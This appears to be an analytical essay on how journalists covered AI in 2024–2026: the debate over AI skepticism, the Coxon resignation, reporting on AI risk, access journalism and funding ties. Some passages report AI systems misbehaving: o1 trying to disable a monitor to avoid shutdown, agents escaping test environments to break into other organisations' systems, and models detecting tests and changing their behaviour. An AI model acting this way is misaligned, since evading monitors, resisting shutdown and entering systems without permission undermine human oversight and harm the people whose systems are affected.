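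Newton supports "real" with evidence of use and spending. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year, and Newton kept a file of surprising uses, such as restoring the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. For "dangerous", he cites OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of trials when researchers led it to believe it would be shut down. He adds that this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious. He also quotes Amazon's security chief, who said that daily attempts to attack its systems had risen from about 100 million to 750 million in six or seven months. This is poor support for the point because the figure doesn't separate out attempts that involved AI.

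According to Newton, the "fake and sucks" camp argues that language models cannot become superintelligent because they only predict text, and that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains. Because the camp considers these limits permanent, he says, it concludes that investors will never get their money back. He associates this view with Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Newton accuses the camp of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raise the ceiling. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, but GPT-4 later answered the same prompts correctly.

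Marcus replied within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He says that he expects AGI to arrive, though not soon and not from language models alone, and that he told Newton so by email before Newton's essay appeared. He also argues that AI can be both overrated and dangerous, rejecting Newton's choice between the two, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda, discriminate against job applicants or help to aim a weapon. The two are close on policy. Marcus wants a regulator and a global treaty, and argues that even a 5% chance that he is wrong about progress slowing would justify preparing now.

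Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, argues that doubting whether AI products work is part of taking their danger seriously. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he distinguishes technology that works as intended but has unexpected effects at scale from technology that doesn't work but ends up in hospitals, courts or police departments anyway. ShotSpotter, a system meant to locate gunfire, illustrates how the press can miss harm from the second kind. In 2012 *The New York Times* covered the privacy questions it raised but took for granted that it worked. In 2024, after cities had spent millions on the system, the newspaper reported on an audit that found it wasted police officers' time.

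Karpf concedes that skeptics have been slow to admit how much the models improved, but points out that the industry's forecasts have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf thinks wrong predictions deserve less forgiveness when they have more money and power behind them.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, disputes how many skeptics believe AI is fake or sucks. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* lists nine kinds of skeptic, including cognitive scientists, critics of AI-made art and writing, teachers, programmers who probe the models' failures and one category for Marcus alone. Riley considers whether eight of these groups hold that belief, and answers no for seven and "kind of" for the eighth, a group of commentators that includes the journalist Ed Zitron and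 the blog Pivot to AI. When Riley pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI. According to Karpf, Newton stood by the label in a follow-up essay.

Two years on, Newton was right that the models had not hit a ceiling. Marcus wrote in his reply that nobody had robustly solved their weakness in mathematical reasoning, and models have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Karpf sided with Marcus on diminishing returns, which now looks premature, although Marcus had allowed that language models might improve if developers added something beyond more data and computing power. Newton was also right that the industry would be large. By Bregman's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Those figures are for revenue rather than profit, so the skeptics may still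 be right to doubt that investors will recover their money.

The division into two camps does not hold up. Newton conceded in his essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but then held him responsible for how useful his arguments are to people who do say that. Safety advocates complain when reporters make the same mistake with them, judging an argument by how it can be used instead of what it claims. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, the tech critic Max Read asked journalists who urge others to take AGI seriously to be precise about what they mean.

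### Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had got out of testing environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *The Wall Street Journal* reported his departure that day in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026). Coxon told the newspaper that he did not want to join a rush to build systems that can improve themselves, and that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

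Colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements the next morning. Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for a slowdown in AI development.

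Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that none of this was new. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to public opinion, which had turned against data centres in February and March, so a large audience was already hostile to the industry. A second explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of the audience.

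Much of the early reporting was careful about attribution. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) quoted the alarming words and attributed them to a speaker. Other reports got details wrong. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but the headline on its story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), gave him three years "at the lab", when he had been at Anthropic for four months. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, called him a safety researcher, although he specialised in training new models on large amounts of data, and replaced his time horizon with Hubinger's ten-year one.

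The headline of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), appears to make the opposite swap, combining Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk over the first four would be about 4%. Hubinger also said that current risks are low, which would push the figure for 2030 lower still. Maxwell (2026) included that remark in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but many headlines had no room for it.

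### The quarrel over the coverage

On 14 September four writers published opposing views. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and demand aggressive regulation. Futrelle relied mainly on the break-ins and an independent report on the OpenAI case, and cited Coxon for a more dramatic statement of the same worry.

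In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Lennard argues that whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms their products already cause. This is Bender and Hanna's distraction argument applied to companies, so the experiments on individual readers don't settle it. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the warnings arrived as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But Hinton, Leike and Sharma gave their warnings before that opposition had become a majority view, so the opposition explains the size of Coxon's audience better than it explains what he said. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during the episode, which counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to attract investors.

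The science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he called extinction a story that the industry had imposed on everyone else, and was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god."

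Ball is half right about the reporters. Several asked about motives, but they asked much less about evidence. The Associated Press reported the suspicion that companies talk up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) established what Coxon stood to gain or lose. On evidence, Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take the warnings seriously because insiders see unreleased models, then admitted that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". It also told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, a few paragraphs after quoting Marks as saying that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

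Ball's claim about the story's origin is weaker, partly because Ball's own article traces the story through Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of them sold AI products. Companies did not invent the idea, though they have spread it and may profit from it.

Other critics complained that the warnings were not useful. Forlini (2026), a senior AI reporter at *Fortune*, wrote that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. The complaints continued in December, when O'Connell (2026) wrote in *The Irish Times*, in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, that the people who give warnings never point to specific companies or projects to shut down. However, Coxon had accused two companies by name, and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause development altogether. The "doomsday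 klaxon" that prompted O'Connell's column was a call by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is a security upgrade.

### What the press reported

The technology journalist Karl Bode made the most specific accusation. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he wrote that Coxon believes software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity, and that Hubinger had given a more than 10% chance that software "goes sentient" and kills everyone. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he went further, writing that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had already gained such awareness.

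The main reports do not support this complaint. Ramkumar's *Journal* article, which Bode links to, opens with a fear of systems that improve themselves and escape control. The Associated Press quoted Coxon on "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire power and resources. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks did not mention awareness or sentience in the statements Axios printed. The closest remark is Coxon's comment in an interview with Axios that models "know when they're being tested", but a model can detect signs of a test and change its behaviour without being conscious. Futrelle, the most alarmed of the writers, told readers that AI agents are not living beings and cannot feel excitement.

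Bode's mistake weakens the whole argument. Software could break into a power company without any awareness, so showing that it isn't sentient does not answer Coxon. Bode makes a stronger point in objecting that Coxon's posts offered no evidence that extinction was near. Bode also accepts that the alarm about automated hacking is "broadly authentic", which puts Bode closer to Futrelle than either headline suggests.

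### Incidents, extinction and one resignation

The two sides failed to address each other's arguments partly because they treated the break-ins, the probability of extinction and the meaning of Coxon's departure as a single issue. The evidence for each is different.

A fair report could state as fact that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into systems they had no permission to enter. The companies admitted it, which hurt their reputations, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests. The report should attribute disputed claims. In mid-September, Futrelle reported, security researchers were alleging more than two dozen further intrusions that OpenAI had not confirmed, and OpenAI called one episode "benign" that outside researchers considered malicious. The report should also give the circumstances. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic,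 September 2026) explains that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Bode's description of hacking software that did what its makers programmed it to do leaves this out.

Whether such incidents make extinction likely is a matter of judgement. They show that agents can pursue a task past the limits their developers set, and that developers can fail to contain them. Extinction would also require much more capable systems, a failure to detect or stop them, and behaviour that kills everyone instead of causing lesser damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the OpenAI case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an expert's impression,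 and there is no scale for measuring it. Futrelle notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

Two people can reasonably disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe after reading the same news. Suppose both think that incidents like these are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who began with a 2% estimate of catastrophe should move to about 6%, and someone who began with 20% should move to about 43%. Nobody knows whether three is the right number, and the incidents don't determine what the starting estimate should be. A reporter could fairly write that the break-ins make a loss of control more plausible and that Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, as long as the article says this is a personal estimate and explains its basis.

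Coxon's resignation is evidence of what he believes, but it adds nothing to the evidence for the break-ins, which the companies had already disclosed. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to believe he resigned as a marketing stunt, although he still held shares in OpenAI. His sincerity doesn't make his forecast accurate. He also didn't expose any hidden wrongdoing, although the Axios headline used the word "whistleblower". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his worry was about the future.

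The support of Hubinger and Marks shows that Coxon described a view that others at Anthropic share. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded lab and probably attracts people who are already worried. For opinion across the industry, reporters had a better source in the open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. The letter shows how many of them wanted the option of going slower, but not how many expect extinction.

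## The complaint that reporters depend on lab leaders and donors

The heads of AI labs choose which reporters they talk to, and critics of access journalism argue that this makes reporters go easy on them. Critics make a related complaint about the donors and companies that pay for some of the reporting.

### How access can bend coverage

An executive can offer a reporter an interview with quotations no competitor has, a briefing a few days before a launch, or an exclusive that brings in subscribers. The company gives up little by offering these. It can also withdraw any of them without giving a reason, by not answering emails or giving the next exclusive to another outlet.

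This dependence can affect coverage even if nobody proposes a bargain. A reporter who has seen a company freeze out a colleague can guess how it would respond to a harsh article, and may drop a question or soften a sentence. Editors feel the same pressure. Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that many publications rely on scoops for readers and subscriptions, and that technology companies prey on this weakness.

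Access could tilt coverage even if no reporter softened their work, because executives choose who interviews them. Suppose 20 reporters cover a company, half of them tough and half gentle, and the company gives eight of its ten interviews a year to the gentle ones. Then 80% of the interviews are gentle, though only half the reporters are. Karl Bode, the journalist who attacked the coverage of Coxon, said in a 2026 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*, that chief executives pick reporters who they know won't really push them.

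In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode defines "CEO said a thing!" journalism as reporting that repeats an executive's every claim "without context, correction, or expert analysis". Such an article might relay a promise to go to Mars without mentioning the speaker's record of missed promises. Bode argues that this kind of reporting turned Elon Musk and Sam Altman into sages.

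Bode doesn't count such articles. His main example from OpenAI is November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he got his job back within days. Bode writes that most access journalists treated the board members as cranks, but the only one he names is Kara Swisher, who mocked "a clod of a board". That is thin evidence about most of a profession. He also blames wealthy media owners at least as much as access. The counts of industry sources described earlier are also limited evidence, because they measure whom reporters quote and not what reporters gave up to get the quotes.

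Bode suggests on the podcast that reporters call an academic who has studied the subject for decades and add a paragraph on whether the executive's claim is plausible. This takes little effort and works whichever explanation of the problem is right.

### A dinner, an investigation and a book

Three pieces of reporting on OpenAI show what reporters can get with access and what they can find without it. In August 2025 the company invited ten reporters to dinner at a San Francisco restaurant with Altman, its chief operating officer and the head of ChatGPT. Casey Newton, whose essay had sorted AI's critics into two camps, described the evening in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 and abruptly cut off older models, which set off the largest user backlash in its history. The executives answered most questions on the record and made some off-the-record remarks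 over dessert. Newton called the invitation a breath of fresh air, because technology companies usually let their chief executives speak to reporters only off the record, if at all, but he also recognised it as damage control.

Altman did admit at the dinner that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". He also made claims that the reporters had no means of checking. He said that revenue from OpenAI's API, the service through which developers pay to use its models, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, and that only "a very small percentage" of people had formed intense relationships with a model. OpenAI holds the usage data, and a percentage without a number is hard to disprove. But Altman spoke on the record to ten reporters, so anyone can hold him to his claims if the data ever become public.

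Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent about a year and a half investigating Altman for *The New Yorker*, which published their article in April 2026 under a headline about whether he can be trusted. They conducted more than 100 interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. Tech Brew reported that they also had memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working there. Altman himself gave them numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

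The accusations came from the documents and from people who had worked with Altman, including a board member who called him "unconstrained by truth". Altman gave the reporters his side in interviews. He said, for example, that he had not resisted leaving Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran until 2019. He also said he had not known until much later that a 2021 regulatory filing still listed him as the firm's chairman.

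Farrow and Marantz's article is a good counterexample to the idea that access leads to gentle treatment. Altman talked to them repeatedly, yet Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*, found it hard to believe after reading their article that he can be trusted. They could risk losing access to him because they had so much other evidence. Few reporters have 18 months for one article, though, and even this one depended on earlier work. Kahn observes that many of its facts had already appeared elsewhere and that much of its force comes from seeing them together.

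Reporters who depend less on Altman may come to depend more on his rivals. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Sutskever has also founded an AI company. Amodei wrote the notes before he had a competing business to promote, so they are better evidence than anything he might say today. Rivalry could still influence which documents reach the press.

Citing an anonymous account, Farrow and Marantz report that Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham disputed this on X, saying he remembered a narrower remark. By his account, Altman had told him that Y Combinator's partners were happy, and when a partner later said otherwise, Graham concluded that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Readers can't tell which version is right because they don't know who the colleagues are. Daring Fireball points out that Graham conspicuously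 avoided calling Altman honest in any of his replies.

Hao had access to OpenAI but later lost it. In 2019, the company let her spend three days in its offices for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*, but controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. Early in her first meeting, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on the problem OpenAI was trying to solve, and Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, paused for about 12 seconds. Her profile, published in 2020, described a non-profit that was secretive despite preaching transparency.

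In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao says that OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years. She gave Cadwalladr a harsher version, saying that the company blacklisted her from ever interviewing its people again. She later learned that Altman had emailed the staff to say that the profile would affect fundraising and that a public fight would only draw more attention to it. Any reporter who heard what happened to Hao would know that a critical profile could end their access to the company.

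Altman gave Hao no interview for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), according to NPR (2025), so she based it on interviews with around 260 other people. Much of it concerns water use and the workers who prepare data for AI systems, subjects that reporters can investigate without a lab's permission. The law professor Tim Wu called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley" in a review quoted in Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). Although the book was independent of the company, it contained an important error. Hao has acknowledged that its figure for one data centre's water use was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and water is central to her case against the industry.

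### What access is good for, and what reporters should disclose

Defenders of access argue that it puts claims on the record and lets reporters ask hard questions. The New Yorker article supports this argument, because without Altman's answers readers would have had only his accusers' account of the Y Combinator filing. Accusations are also less likely to be wrong when the accused has had a chance to answer them.

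The value of an interview depends on its terms. A remark over dessert may help a reporter understand the company, but readers never see it and can't check how it influenced the article. A full transcript is the most open option. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* publishes the whole conversation, on the principle that Altman deserves the same treatment as the head of a listed company. Readers can then see which questions the interviewer asked and which he didn't, though the executive still decides who gets the interview.

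Reporters may also have personal ties to the companies they cover. Newton opens his account of the dinner by disclosing that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, and links to a longer ethics statement. He normally pays his own way at such events, but paying for one seat at OpenAI's table would have been awkward, so he gave $200 to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The donation addresses the free meal, which is a smaller problem than his boyfriend's job. A partner's job at a rival lab could make a columnist harder on OpenAI, or more inclined to believe in the industry as a whole. Disclosing the relationship helps readers watch for these biases, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

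Commercial ties can bias an outlet against a company as well as in its favour. Before interviewing Hao for its podcast, The Intercept (2026) told listeners that it was a party to a lawsuit against OpenAI. An outlet that is suing a company has a reason to welcome that company's critics, so it should tell its audience about the lawsuit, just as an outlet that takes the company's money should disclose that.

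### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a three-hour weekday live show about technology and business hosted by two former entrepreneurs, Jordi Hays and John Coogan. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the price was in "the low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and that its advertising business will now wind down. Even at $100 million, OpenAI would have paid 20 times that annual revenue and then given the revenue up, so it presumably wanted something other than profit.

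In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and called this independence "foundational to their credibility". Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the founders, a clause in the deal protects this independence. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show is live. He also said that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years.

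The promise covers what the hosts say on the show, but the announcement says that OpenAI will also use their "comms and marketing instincts" elsewhere in the company. It places TBPN under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Fortune noted that OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time and may have bought the show partly to hire its hosts. Coogan and Hays can be free to criticise OpenAI on the show and still have to help sell it, which is not what most newsrooms mean by independence.

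Critics see the purchase as a way to bypass reporters. Kahn calls it perhaps the most extreme case yet of "going direct", in which technology companies use social media and their own programmes to avoid questions executives would rather not answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* links the purchase to AI's poor public image, which Silicon Valley partly blames on the traditional press. Futrelle (2026), in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, says TBPN draws about 70,000 viewers a show and calls its interviews "puffball".

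If that description is fair, the public lost little scrutiny when the show changed hands. The more serious worry is that reporters could lose bargaining power. Executives accept hard questions to reach a reporter's audience, and a lab with its own popular show has less reason to accept them.

But owning a show doesn't guarantee an audience. Futrelle recounts how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tired of critical coverage, launched a publication called Future.com in 2021 and gave up on it in less than a year and a half. TBPN became prominent by attracting leaders from across the industry, including Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, and Axios doubts that OpenAI's competitors will keep coming. If they stay away, the show may turn into ordinary corporate video, and reporters will have lost much less leverage than the critics fear.

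### Who pays for the reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Shakeel Hashim works, pays early-career reporters to spend several months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Several of its donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think AI could be catastrophic. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* identifies the largest donor as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. The fellowship grew from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

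In autumn 2025 Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because one of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, responded that the centre keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. He also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

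OpenAI pays for journalism too. In 2025 it agreed to fund four new Axios newsrooms for three years, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios would describe the sum only as "significant", Nieman Lab reported. In 2023 OpenAI also gave $5 million, plus $5 million in software credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local news. It has since promised the project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. A September announcement by OpenAI (2026) also lists over 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for two journalism schools and a training programme that has reached more than 165 newsrooms.

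A fair way to judge this money is to ask the same questions about both funders: who chose the story, who edited it, what the newsroom told readers and whether anyone found an error.

The public has only assurances about who chooses the stories. Tarbell says that fellows and their newsrooms decide, and Axios says that it has editorial independence. There is slightly better evidence about who edits the stories. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows, though none would discuss it on the record. Axios provides the editors for its new newsrooms.

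NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story helped to pay the reporter, and OpenAI was right to object. Crosson's firewall doesn't answer that objection, because readers can't judge a firewall if they don't know about the funding. Axios ended its article on the American Journalism Project grant by disclosing that OpenAI licenses its archive and helps to fund its local expansion, which is what NBC should have done. It still hasn't published the amount.

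Tani found that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the NBC story but not to what it reported. The funding is therefore a reason to check the article, but not a reason to disbelieve it. The same applies to an Axios story from Pittsburgh.

Tani thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters from a funder with a point of view, because trust in the media is so low. He grants that the fellows have produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Semafor, where he works, briefly had a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing anything by the fellow. An expert on the ethics of non-profit journalism declined to comment to Tani, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

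A funder can also influence which subjects reporters cover without changing any articles. The Washington Examiner reviewed the work of the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But the stories it lists are mostly about current harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bias and the energy that data centres use. Bender and Hanna, who want less talk of extinction, ask for many of the same stories. The review has no comparison group, so it can't show that fellows choose different subjects from other AI reporters.

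The Examiner makes a better point about staffing. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary somebody else pays. If donors pay for reporters who cover AI but not housing, a newsroom will come to cover AI more, even though its editors choose every story freely.

OpenAI's grants raise a different form of this problem. Most local reporters don't cover AI labs, but local newsrooms do cover fights over data centres, which OpenAI needs in large numbers. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told Nieman Lab that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI and that it plans to keep the four newsrooms open if the funding stops. Readers can check published articles about data centres for mistakes and missing disclosures, but they can't tell when an editor has decided not to assign one.
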